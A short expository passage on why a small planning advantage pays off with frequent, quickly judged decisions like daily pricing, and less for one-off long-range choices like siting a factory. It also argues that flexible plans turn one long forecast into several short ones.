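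A small advantage in planning adds up only when decisions come often and their results come soon. Someone who sets prices every morning can see the effect by evening and adjust them the next day, so she needs only short forecasts and has many chances to use her advantage. But the best site for a factory that will run for 30 years depends on wages, wars and technologies decades away. By the chaotic-growth formula, measuring the present a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten doubling times. The company may also build just one such factory, which gives a slightly better planner too few decisions for her skill to outweigh luck.

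Few plans are that rigid, however. A company can build half the factory, lease the land instead of buying it, or choose machines that can make several products. Each choice lets the company rely on several short-range predictions instead of a single long-range one. A machine that can't predict conditions in 2056 any better than a person might still be better at detecting in 2031 that the plan has gone wrong.
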